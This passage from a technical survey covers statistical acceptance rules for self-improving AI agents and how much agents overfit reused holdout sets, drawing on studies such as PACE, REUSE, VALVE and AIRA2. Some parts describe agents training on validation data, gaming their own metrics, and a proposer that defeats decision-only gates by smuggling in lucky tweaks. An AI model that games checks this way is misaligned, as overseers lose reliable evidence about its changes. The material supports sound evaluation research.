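A rejected candidate may have broken one of the agent's tools, or it may have helped with most bugs and failed badly on databases. The agent would respond differently to each case, but it can't distinguish them from one bit of feedback. Bertran and colleagues compared final performance, which doesn't show how many attempts the agents wasted on wrong explanations. Revealing scores didn't raise any model's average in the SEAL experiments, but an overall score doesn't explain why a candidate failed either.

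The loss was probably small for the research agents, because they could learn a lot from the training data. They could watch the training error and, in principle, set aside some training examples for their own tests. A coding agent can also read complete logs from its practice tasks without using any of the budget. These logs are useful if the practice tasks cause the same kinds of failure as the hidden ones. If only the hidden tasks involve databases, the agent may receive ten rejections in a row without any clue why.

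Developers could report more if they added tasks. Suppose the evaluator also names which of eight kinds of bug the candidate handled worst. That adds three bits per round, so over ten rounds the developers would need about 4,200 more tasks to keep the limit at 5 points.

Developers can often get detailed feedback more efficiently from a separate dataset than from the holdout. Dwork and colleagues describe SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. A "yes" tells the analyst that a result has failed a check but not what the correct value is. They recommend estimating that value on other data, which can be more efficient than adding numbers to the holdout's answers. For the coding agent, the developers could set aside 100 tasks for diagnosis and give the agent the full logs from those tasks,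 which would then belong to the development set.

### Information outside the count

The description-length bound holds only if *M* counts every way the acceptance set can influence the candidates. One leaked kilobyte can add as many as 8,000 bits. With 500 tasks, the formula then allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it no longer rules out any amount of overfitting, even if the agent doesn't use the leak.

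Some of this extra information comes from the design of the loop rather than from a leak. In systems that keep an archive, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores affect which version the agent edits next. A choice among 64 archived versions can reveal up to six bits, even if the agent never sees a score. If the evaluator replies as soon as it finishes, its running time can also reveal information. A delay of 1 to 64 minutes, measured to the minute, can add up to six more bits. Replying at a fixed time prevents this.

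Agents that share their results also need one combined budget. Blum and Hardt's guarantee for a full leaderboard, with a separate Ladder for each team, assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a given accuracy can be guaranteed with a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of accounts. If ten copies of the coding agent each receive one bit per round and share it with the others, the developers have to count ten bits per round.

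Limiting the official feedback makes no difference if the proposer can access the acceptance set directly. Bertran and colleagues showed this by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, usually because the agents had trained on the validation data. The experiment was designed to encourage overfitting, and some tasks also had added label errors or much smaller validation sets, one with only 200 images.

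Contamination from pretraining is harder to rule out. Bertran and colleagues argue that it had little effect in their main experiments, since the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best models. For ImageNet, they also prohibited pretrained image models, whose training data might have overlapped with the validation set. But they acknowledge that these observations are not conclusive.

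## How strong must the evidence be before a change is accepted?

Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change makes false promotions rarer but blocks more real improvements, unless the developers also add tasks.

The simplest rule is to keep a candidate whenever its score rises, which requires almost no evidence. Suppose a useless edit changes the result on 50 of 500 hidden tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. The edited agent will then beat the original 44% of the time and tie 11% of the time.

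### Counting only the tasks that differ

A paired comparison runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores the tasks that both solve or both fail, since these provide no evidence about which version is better. Each of the remaining *M* tasks is a win if only the candidate solves it and a loss if only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each of these tasks has at most a 50% chance of being a win. The sign test, a close relative of McNemar's test, therefore calculates the probability that *M* fair coin flips would give at least as many heads as the candidate has wins. This probability is the *p*-value.

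The file-viewing tool won 31 of the 50 tasks on which results differed, which gives a *p*-value of about 6%. A rule that accepts a change only if its *p*-value is below 5% would reject the tool, which needed 32 wins to pass.

Rejecting the tool may be the wrong decision. Statistical power is the probability that a test accepts a change that really helps. If the tool really improves the agent by 2.4 points, as the developers measured, it has only about a 44% chance of passing this test on 500 tasks. Raising the power to 80% would take about 1,100 tasks.

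### PACE: testing by betting

Developers would like to stop testing a candidate as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test this is risky, because someone who checks the *p*-value after every task has many chances to catch it below 5% by luck. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes an acceptance rule that allows such checks. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1.
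2. At each differing task, it bets half its wealth that it will win.
3. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
4. If its wealth reaches 20, the rule accepts the candidate and stops.
5. If the tasks run out first, the rule rejects it.

Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5<sup>8</sup> is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1.

The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, each bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. Its average wealth therefore stays at 1, no matter when the betting stops. If more than one in 20 such candidates reached a wealth of 20, the average would exceed 1. This argument is a simple case of Ville's inequality. It shows that the test is "anytime-valid", which means the error rate holds even if the developers check after every task.

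The bet size affects the test's power. If half the wealth is bet on each differing task, the file-viewing tool's 31 wins and 19 losses would leave it with about 0.55, less than it started with, although an early winning streak could have taken it to 20 before then. At that bet size, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the differing tasks. A bet of 24% would suit the tool's record best, but would still leave it with only about 4.3.

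ZayxShawn tested the rule on school math problems, using small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another LLM proposed edits to the models' prompts. The acceptance set had 40 problems. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. In the other, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The table compares PACE with greedy acceptance, ZayxShawn's name for the simplest rule. An accepted edit counts as false if accuracy on 120 separate problems didn't rise.

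| Setting | Model size | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: share false | PACE: edits accepted per run | Final change, greedy | Final change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Harmful instruction | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
| No large gain available | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 points |
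| No large gain available | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No large gain available | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 points | 0 points |

With the harmful instruction, PACE accepted exactly one edit per run, and none of these acceptances was false. But that is only ten edits across the two models, and the real improvement was easy to recognise. PACE's 20-point lead over greedy acceptance with the 3B model is also uncertain, because the greedy results varied widely across five runs.

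An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well as the betting test with the harmful instruction, and also accepted fewer than one edit per run in the other setting. The experiments are therefore good evidence for using some statistical test, but not for preferring the betting test. Its main measured advantage was that it could stop early, so it needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

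A set of 40 tasks also limits PACE to large gains. A candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, so if each task counts once, it must lead by at least 20 percentage points when it is accepted. ZayxShawn replaced the harmful instruction with a milder one that lowered performance by about 18 points. PACE recovered an average of 14 of those points, and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

### Does reuse undo the guarantee?

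PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that submits 100 useless candidates may get up to five promoted on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this but argues that reusing the same tasks doesn't compound the error as it does under greedy acceptance, because each decision has its own 5% limit. The theorem doesn't cover how earlier results affect later candidates, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

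Sun and colleagues object that this limit, like the standard corrections for repeated testing, assumes that candidates are independent of the tasks used to judge them. The majority vote over 1,000 lists of random guesses is an extreme example of a candidate that violates this assumption. It gets 79% of the hidden questions right but would get only 50% of new ones. Against an incumbent that guesses at random, it would win about 79% of the questions on which their results differ, and its wealth would typically reach 20 after about 17 of them. PACE would almost certainly accept this useless candidate, so its error rate here would be close to 100%.

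The attacker in that example learns whether each list scored above half. An agent that sees only PACE's decisions learns much less, because the rule rejects nearly all useless candidates. But Sun and colleagues prove that an agent can defeat a rule using only its decisions if the rule's threshold rises too slowly.

In the proof, the proposer attaches a tweak with no real effect to a small genuine improvement. It sizes the improvement so that the rule accepts the pair only if the tweak happens to do well on the acceptance set. Each acceptance therefore identifies a lucky tweak. After enough acceptances, the proposer submits a candidate that strengthens all the lucky tweaks and contains no new improvement, and the rule accepts it. The proof uses artificial tasks with scores between 0 and 1, and the proposer knows the rule's thresholds exactly, so an ordinary agent is unlikely to do this by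 accident.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a per-candidate test did much better than this worst case. They applied McNemar's test at the 5% level to every candidate and showed the proposer the scores. With 2,000 evaluation examples, four of about 190 promotions were false, compared with nearly a fifth under the simplest rule. ZayxShawn's claim therefore seems roughly right for some ordinary searches, but PACE can't guarantee it.

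### REUSE: dividing the error budget among possible histories

Sun and colleagues' own rule, REUSE, applies to a whole run in which every candidate is tested on the same acceptance set. The proposer sees only which candidates the rule promoted, so each possible history of decisions determines the candidates, as in the description-length bound. A sign test is valid for each of these candidates, and the remaining problem is to limit the total error across all possible histories.

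Suppose the rule is about to judge *K* candidates in round *t*, after *p* promotions. There are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds in which those promotions happened, and *K*<sup>*p*</sup> ways to choose the winners. For each history, the rule makes *K* comparisons. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>],

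where *α* is the error budget for the whole run. The last two factors cancel the number of comparisons. The first two spread the budget over rounds and numbers of promotions, using the fact that 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + … adds up to 1. The allowances for all possible comparisons therefore add up to at most *α*. If *α* is 0.05, then with at least 95% probability every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

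REUSE assigns half of each error allowance to the sign test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. Adding up these bounds gives a certified minimum for the agent's total progress. Comparing the latest version directly with the first one needs its own error budget, but it can give a higher minimum because it subtracts one margin of error instead of one for every promotion.

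For large samples, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* ln(2/*δ*)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share on which the two versions differ. The table uses one candidate per round, 2,000 tasks, *d* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Histories with that many promotions | Error allowance | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
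| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.0000025 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 3 | 156,849 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 5.3 points |

Three promotions raise the limit by 1.6 points, slightly more than 99 rounds of rejections do. Combining small improvements on the development set and submitting them together is therefore better than using a promotion for each.

Testing fewer candidates also lowers the limit. With eight candidates per round, the last limit in the table would be 6.0 points. If the agent uses the development set to pick one of the eight and submits only that one, *K* is 1 and the limit stays at 5.3.

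The formula describes a limit for very large samples, so "reliably" needs some qualification. On 2,000 tasks, a candidate whose true gain is exactly 2.3 points in round 1, or 5.3 points in the last case, would pass only about 70% of the time. On the coding agent's 500 tasks, REUSE would require 35 wins out of 50 in the first round, so it would reject the file-viewing tool.

These rising thresholds may be unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow with the number of promotions at roughly the rate REUSE uses. Their proof doesn't cover pass-or-fail scores, so a less demanding rule may exist for those.

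### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared acceptance rules in the classifier experiment that supplied the earlier figures on false promotions. The classifier had to recognise one of the seven types of forest cover in the Covertype dataset, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed the changes. The table gives total false promotions over 30 runs.

| Rule | Gain (2,000 examples) | Promotions per run | False promotions | Gain (10,000 examples) | Promotions per run | False promotions |
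|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 14.2 | 71 |
| SICA-style archive | 6.36 points | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 points | 12.5 | 62 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine style | 3.89 points | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 points | 7.2 | 18 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 points | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 points | 6.5 | 0 |
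| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 points | 5.9 | 0 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the error budget equally among all planned comparisons. Here, 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each allow for 1,600 comparisons, so the threshold for each is 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. With an acceptance set of 2,000 examples, few real improvements could meet that threshold, and the classifier gained only 2.35 points. With 10,000 examples, the same rule did nearly as well as the others, which suggests that its strictness limited progress mainly because the smaller set had too few examples.

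Sun and colleagues say that SGM, a "statistical Gödel machine" that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides its error budget in a similar way. They also mention a 2026 method by Sengupta that issues anytime-valid certificates for self-evolving agents under a global error budget. They object to both methods for the same reason they object to PACE.

REUSE gained 7.02 points without a false promotion, but this may not be because it divides the error budget better than Bonferroni does. The two rules ran under different conditions. Only REUSE hid the evaluation scores from the proposer, and only REUSE let the proposer use the development data to work on drafts before submitting them.

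The drafts probably explain much of the difference. Even with one candidate per round, REUSE's sign test is easier to pass than the Bonferroni test only in the first 19 rounds, or the first 5 if there has already been a promotion, and it is stricter after that. REUSE's promotions also averaged about 2.2 points each, compared with about 0.5 for the simplest rule. A fair test of the error budget would give every rule the same drafts and feedback.

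The false promotions did little damage in this experiment. The simplest rule made 75 of them and still ended with the same gain as REUSE, since most of its other promotions were real improvements. A false promotion could do much more harm in a coding agent if, for example, it removed a safeguard that the tasks rarely test.

Covertype is also an easy setting for careful statistics, because evaluation takes little compute and a fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same example. Sun and colleagues consider coding and post-training natural next steps, but they haven't tested REUSE on either.

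### A lenient rule that still helped

Strict proof may be unnecessary if the main danger is a slow build-up of useless changes. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* describes VALVE, a system that collects written advice for coding agents. After attempting a task, the agent may propose new advice. VALVE tests each proposal by running the agent with and without the advice on a fixed set of 50 validation tasks, three times each, and accepts the advice if the success rate rises by at least 2 points.

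A rise of 2 points is only three more successes in 150 attempts. At the noise level the researchers assume for their final evaluation, a useless update would pass about a fifth of the time.

VALVE also gives a guarantee for a reused acceptance set, based on a count of histories like the one in REUSE. This guarantee limits how much an accepted update can harm the agent, but doesn't prove that the update helps. With 50 tasks, up to 100 decisions and the same noise level, it limits the loss from the first accepted update to about 12 points.

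The system nevertheless worked well in practice. The researchers ran three LLMs on four software projects, with about 1,000 tasks in each run. Average success on 100 separate tasks was 63.9% without any advice, 64.9% when the agent kept all its advice, and 78.9% with the acceptance rule. With the rule, success fell by an average of 1.5 points between a run's best checkpoint and its last, compared with 6.1 points without it, and the collections of advice were about 11 times smaller.

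Pieces of useless advice that are harmless individually can do harm together, because they take up space in the prompt and can hide advice the agent needs. A lenient test that rejects most proposals may prevent much of this harm. In a comparison with one LLM on one project, final success was 80.0% with no validation tasks, 85.0% with 10, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. Each setting had only one run, so the exact relationship between the number of validation tasks and success is uncertain.

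The 100 separate tasks give much firmer evidence about the finished agents. Their margin of error is 4.8 points at 95% confidence, and 10 of the 12 measured gains exceeded it. The rule also lengthened the average run from 50.6 hours to 122.1.

### Fresh tasks for every candidate

Developers could avoid the problem of reusing tasks by drawing new ones for each candidate. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires them to freeze the candidate before drawing its tasks. The candidate then can't depend on the tasks used to judge it, whatever the agent learned earlier. Repeated testing still requires a correction, so later candidates get smaller error allowances.

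In the earlier example with 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, using fresh tasks in every round would lower the smallest detectable gain in round 100 from 5.3 points to about 3.6. But 100 rounds would use 200,000 tasks instead of 2,000.

Lonkar's own requirements are much higher. To detect a candidate that exceeds the required improvement by 10 points, the method needs 16,913 evaluation tasks for the first candidate and 46,386 for the hundredth. The formula gives a total of about 4 million tasks per metric for the first 100 candidates. These numbers are so large partly because the formula assumes the worst case and doesn't use the fact that two versions usually agree on most tasks.

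They also exclude the tasks needed to check the grader, which number 67,651 for the first candidate alone. Lonkar includes this check because more tasks can't correct a grader that favours certain candidates. In one set of simulations, a biased grader overstated the candidates' gains by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while a rule that first estimated and corrected for the bias accepted none. But when the tasks used for that estimate showed much less bias than the real ones, the corrected rule accepted harmful candidates in every run. Lonkar hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

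### When to retire an acceptance set

Most developers can't get fresh tasks for every round, but they can replace the acceptance set from time to time. Lonkar, like Meiklejohn, stops counting tasks as fresh for a candidate once results on those tasks have influenced its design. Developers then need new tasks or a method, such as REUSE, that accounts for the reuse. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires new reference data after every adopted change.

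With REUSE, the developers can plan before the run when to replace the acceptance set. Suppose they want to detect gains of 4 points, with one candidate per round, 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement. The set lasts for 332 rounds if no candidate is promoted, but only up to round 33 after one promotion and round 14 after two. Because promotions use up the set much faster than rejections do, a fixed schedule such as "replace the tasks every 50 rounds" would suit few runs.

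When the developers switch to a new set, they need to score the incumbent on it before judging the next candidate. The count of histories restarts at one, since no earlier decision depended on the new tasks, but the error budget carries over. To keep a 5% limit for the whole run, the developers have to split it across the sets, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. They can add the old tasks to the development set.

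An acceptance set can also become useless because the agent gets too good at it. Suppose the coding agent solves 493 of its 500 hidden tasks. Even a perfect candidate could win only the remaining seven, but PACE and the first round of REUSE both require at least eight wins, so neither rule could accept any candidate. The set is then saturated, and the developers need harder tasks.

Some rules reach this point much earlier. Cai and colleagues' rule requires the gains on tasks the incumbent fails to exceed the largest permitted losses on tasks it solves, plus the measurement error. Suppose the incumbent solves 90% of tasks, the rule permits an average loss of up to 5 points on those, and the measurement errors add up to 6 points. The rule then can't approve any change, because the incumbent's success rate is above the limit of 89.5%. They also describe a rule that raises this limit by measuring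 each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst.

A rule that only forbids losses doesn't get stuck in this way. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and memory. A protected program tests each rewrite on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The program rejects the rewrite if either score falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the rewritten agent costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, because a jump that large may come from an error or from cheating.

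On a saturated holdout, this gate could still accept harmless changes, but the scores would provide almost no evidence that any of them helped. Its decisions would then depend largely on the cost limit. The gate has been applied to only one rewrite so far, a set of written lessons that the agent had compiled from its own runs, and rejected it for its cost. A single rejection on cost doesn't show how well the score conditions separate good changes from bad ones.

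The permitted losses of 0.03 could also add up over many rewrites, as with SEAL's tolerance. Lonkar's method prevents this by comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version, instead of the incumbent, on important abilities. If the developers replace that reference version, they test the new one against the old one on fresh tasks and add any permitted loss to a running total. After three replacements with a tolerance of 1 point each, and a tolerance of 2 points for the current candidate, the agent could be at most 5 points worse than the original on any of these abilities, if all the tests gave valid results.

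## How much overfitting do real agent searches show?

Overfitting can be enormous in the theoretical worst case, but in the searches that researchers have checked, it ranges from almost none to a complete failure to generalise. One way to compare these searches is to divide the improvement on fresh examples by the improvement on the examples that guided the search, which gives the share of the gain that carries over. This share was about 94% in the Covertype experiment and about 69% for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot.

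### Thirty-four methods and six models

The most complete failure comes from an appendix to *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies the speed of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Full benchmarks of such agents are expensive to run, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a method for choosing a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the whole benchmark.

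The agent had the results of six models on 107 tasks. It could change how its method picked 32 of those tasks and how it turned the results into a prediction. The researchers scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw this validation error and tried again. The results of a seventh model stayed hidden throughout the search.

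Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

The method has to work for new models, and the validation set contains only six, so it provides little evidence despite its 107 tasks. The score depended on matching twelve numbers, two for each model. There are about 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so many methods will match those numbers by coincidence. Even for one method fixed in advance, the description-length bound for six examples would allow an error of 55 points.

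The agent also had every model's results from the beginning, and each model's results helped to fit the method in five of the six rounds of scoring, so this was not a sealed acceptance set. The estimate of the final error is also imprecise because it comes from a single held-out model. In the paper's main experiments, which used nine models on a different benchmark, the average error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51. One extra task is unlikely to matter that much, so differences of about two points are probably mostly luck. But a method that could predict new models to within 0.01 points would not have missed the seventh model by 4 points.

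### Equal validation scores, opposite test results

In a search for a formula used in chemistry, the outcome seems to have depended on which LLM made the proposals. Chemists use density functional theory to calculate the energies of molecules from the distribution of their electrons. The calculation requires an approximate formula called an exchange-correlation functional, and people have proposed more than 200. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) started from ωB97M-V, one of the best human designs, and had an LLM propose changes to it for 400 iterations.

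For each proposal, the system fitted the formula's free parameters on a training split and scored the result on a validation split. The LLM could read the scores and written diagnoses of earlier attempts. The researchers reserved a test split for the final report. They ran the search with two LLMs, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and under two sets of rules. The first set enforced physical laws, such as symmetry between the two directions of electron spin, and the second added a check on numerical stability. The table shows errors in kilocalories per mole.

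| Proposing model | Rules | Validation error | Test error | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting formula) | – | 4.02 | 3.64 | – |
| Seed 2.0 | Physical | 3.65 | 3.41 | −0.23 |
| Seed 2.0 | Physical and numerical | 3.78 | 3.44 | −0.20 |
| GPT 5.4 | Physical | 3.74 | 3.78 | +0.14 |
| GPT 5.4 | Physical and numerical | 3.65 | 3.96 | +0.32 |

The first and last of the four discovered formulas have the same validation error, but on the test split one is 6% better than the starting formula and the other is 9% worse. For Seed 2.0, 62% and 83% of the validation gains carried over to the test split, while for GPT 5.4 none did. GAS22, an older formula found by evolutionary search without an LLM, has a test error of 3.19, lower than all four.

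The paper's headline measure hides much of this difference. It combines the validation and test splits and leaves out a set of rare-gas data, following the practice for ωB97M-V. By that measure, all four formulas improve on the starting point, including GPT 5.4's second one, which improves by 4.2%. But the validation split had guided the search, so a good score on it was no longer independent evidence.

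Duston and colleagues trace the overfitting to how GPT 5.4 made proposals. To keep the search varied, the system assigned each proposal an older formula to build on, often a mediocre one. GPT 5.4 tended to take the current best formula instead, freeze its parameters and add a small correction. Each correction's parameters were fitted to the training data, but the correction was kept only if it improved results on the validation split. Hundreds of such additions can gradually fit the validation split, much as the analyst in the earlier simulation did by combining 500 useless attributes. Seed 2.0's proposals varied much more.

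Two more results support this explanation. When the researchers removed the parts of the system that kept the search varied, it produced a formula with 61 frozen parameters and only four newly trained ones. That formula set a record on validation but did much worse than ωB97M-V on the test split. When they extended a search under the stricter rules from 400 to 800 iterations, the validation error fell slightly while the test error rose substantially. Duston and colleagues call this "data leakage". In the terms used here, it is adaptive overfitting, because the proposer's permitted feedback was enough to produce it.

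The comparison between the two LLMs is weaker evidence. The paper reports only one formula for each LLM under each set of rules. If the choice of LLM made no difference, GPT 5.4's two formulas would be the worst two of the four about one time in six by chance. The validation and test splits also differ in difficulty. The researchers moved two unusual molecules from the test split to the validation split because those molecules provided a useful signal, so even a real improvement might not be the same size on both splits.

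### Noise or overfitting?

Overfitting to the holdout is one reason a search can do worse on new data, and noisy evaluation is another. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *AIRA2*. Their system, from Meta, writes programs for past machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. With an earlier Meta system, AIRA-dojo, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal in such competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points.

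No developer could choose submissions this way in practice. The gap of 9 to 13 points also overstates the harm from overfitting, because part of it comes from picking submissions that scored well on the test set by luck (the winner's curse), which no validation method could remove.

The rest has several possible causes. AIRA-dojo's agents scored their programs on data splits they drew themselves, so a weak program could win because its split was easy, and later programs could then be built on it. Agents could also game their own metric. Some evaluation code had bugs, and one gave a perfect score regardless of the data, which invalidated everything the search built on that result.

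Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced this with a procedure they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. For each competition they split the labelled data once, into three parts:

- The agents train their programs on 80%.
- A separate evaluator scores every program on another 10%, the search set. The agents see the scores but not the labels.
- The last 10% serves only to choose the final program after the search ends.

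The researchers then measure the result on the competition's own test data and report it as the agent's percentile rank among the original entrants, with 100 as the best.

| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The difference is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4). Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the benefit is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The older result was measured in medal rates, and by that measure the new procedure added 11.3 and 13.6 points, about as much as AIRA-dojo's whole gap. However, the two systems differ too much to subtract one figure from the other.

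With the new procedure, choosing the final program by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72. Choosing it with the untouched 10% instead of the search set also made hardly any difference. If the search had badly overfitted the search set, choosing with the untouched data should have led to better final programs. Test results also kept improving through 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not overfitting, caused the decline that earlier studies had reported.

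The paper's evidence supports the claim that overfitting was small in these runs, but it doesn't establish that noise caused all the rest. The new procedure simultaneously fixed the splits, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and separated the final choice from the search. The paper tests only the last of these changes separately, so some of the 15 to 20 points may come from preventing bugs and gaming.

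The test of the final choice could also miss overfitting shared by all the leading programs, because the search set guided their development whichever data was used for the final selection. If they had all overfitted to the same degree, the untouched 10% would have ranked them in much the same order as the search set did. The steady rise in test results makes severe overfitting of this kind unlikely, but a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the last 4 percentile points and an unknown amount of lost progress during the search. The experiments don't show how much of the original 9 to 13 points it explains.

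Using one fixed set did better here than using splits the agents drew themselves, even though a fixed set can become less reliable with reuse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

### Searches with little visible overfitting

In ordinary runs with numerical scores, Bertran and colleagues let research agents try up to several hundred changes on each of eight tasks. Seven tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout.

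Good results are also possible with far fewer examples. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) describes RoboPhD, a system that evolves agents, which are programs made of calls to several LLMs. Its pool had 100 examples for DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and 66 for PaperFindingBench, a set of literature searches. In each iteration, the system scored three agents on a random batch from the pool, and an LLM read their code and their results on each example before writing the next agent. The system hid nothing about the pool from this LLM.

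A public leaderboard scored the finished agents on 900 other DS-1000 problems and 267 other PaperFindingBench problems. The best DS-1000 agent scored 87.3% at 5.4 cents per problem, compared with 84.9% at 24.7 cents for the best competitor. On PaperFindingBench, the best agent scored 50.1% and the best competitor 43.3%. Borthwick submitted 17 agents, so choosing the best afterwards inflates the top scores slightly through luck, but probably not enough to explain the lead of nearly 7 points on PaperFindingBench.

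These scores show that the search produced agents that work on new problems, but they don't measure how much it overfitted, because an agent that scores 87% on new problems may have scored several points higher on its pool. The runs were also short. Each iteration evaluates three agents on a batch of 20 examples for DS-1000 or 14 for PaperFindingBench, so the budgets of 580 to 800 evaluations on DS-1000 and about 600 on PaperFindingBench allow only about 10 to 14 iterations, each with one new agent.

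A flat test score doesn't prove that a search overfitted. In the harness-evolution study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the average score on new tasks didn't change. The search could have fitted its 45 search tasks too closely, or it could have found nothing useful.

### Older evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers worried about overfitting to reused holdout sets long before agents ran the searches. For years they had used the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, choosing each new method partly by its score on them. Bertran and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies that looked for this overfitting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by the original procedures and found that accuracy dropped noticeably. But methods that scored better on the old images mostly scored better on the new ones too, which suggests that the new images were harder and that most of the progress was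 real. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Later work proposed several reasons for the limited overfitting. Competing models make similar predictions, so a test set that happens to favor one mostly favors the others too. Guessing gains less on a task with many classes than on a yes/no task. Human researchers may also respond to results in limited, habitual ways, unlike the attackers in the worst-case proofs. However, a 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the selected settings were worse than the defaults.

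### The compressibility hypothesis

Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that successful machine-learning strategies can be described briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the method they keep usually combines a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a training schedule. Anyone who knows the field could rebuild it from a sentence or two.

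If so, the description-length bound can apply even when the proposer received exact scores. Hundreds of exact scores could in principle lead to an enormous number of different models. But if a short message is enough to rebuild the winning model, that model resembles one from a much smaller set, the models a competent builder would produce from each possible message. That set doesn't depend on the validation data.

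This is hard to test on people, who can't forget what they have seen. An LLM agent starts afresh in each session, which makes the following procedure possible:

1. One agent, the explorer, searches for a good model with numerical validation scores.
2. A second agent reads the record of the search and describes the winning strategy within a fixed number of tokens.
3. A third agent, the reproducer, receives this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or the record.
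4. The evaluator compares the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's. The strategy counts as reproduced if the new score is at most 5% worse in relative terms.

The researchers applied this to 41 checkpoints, the points at which an explorer had set a new best score. With prompts of at most 32 tokens, the reproducers matched 38 of the 41. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompts left out too much. Reproducers given no description only reached the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

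One explorer trained a small language model with about 30 non-default settings. Five reproducers tried prompts of each length from 64 tokens down to 4. Performance held up down to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8, where the prompt was too short to include the batch size and two details of the network.

RoboPhD's best DS-1000 agent may be a similar case. It is 1,226 lines long, but its core idea fits in a sentence: have three LLMs write solutions, run them all, accept a result that most of them agree on, and consult more models only when they disagree. It is an open question whether a fresh agent could match its score from that sentence alone.

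### Using compression to catch overfitting

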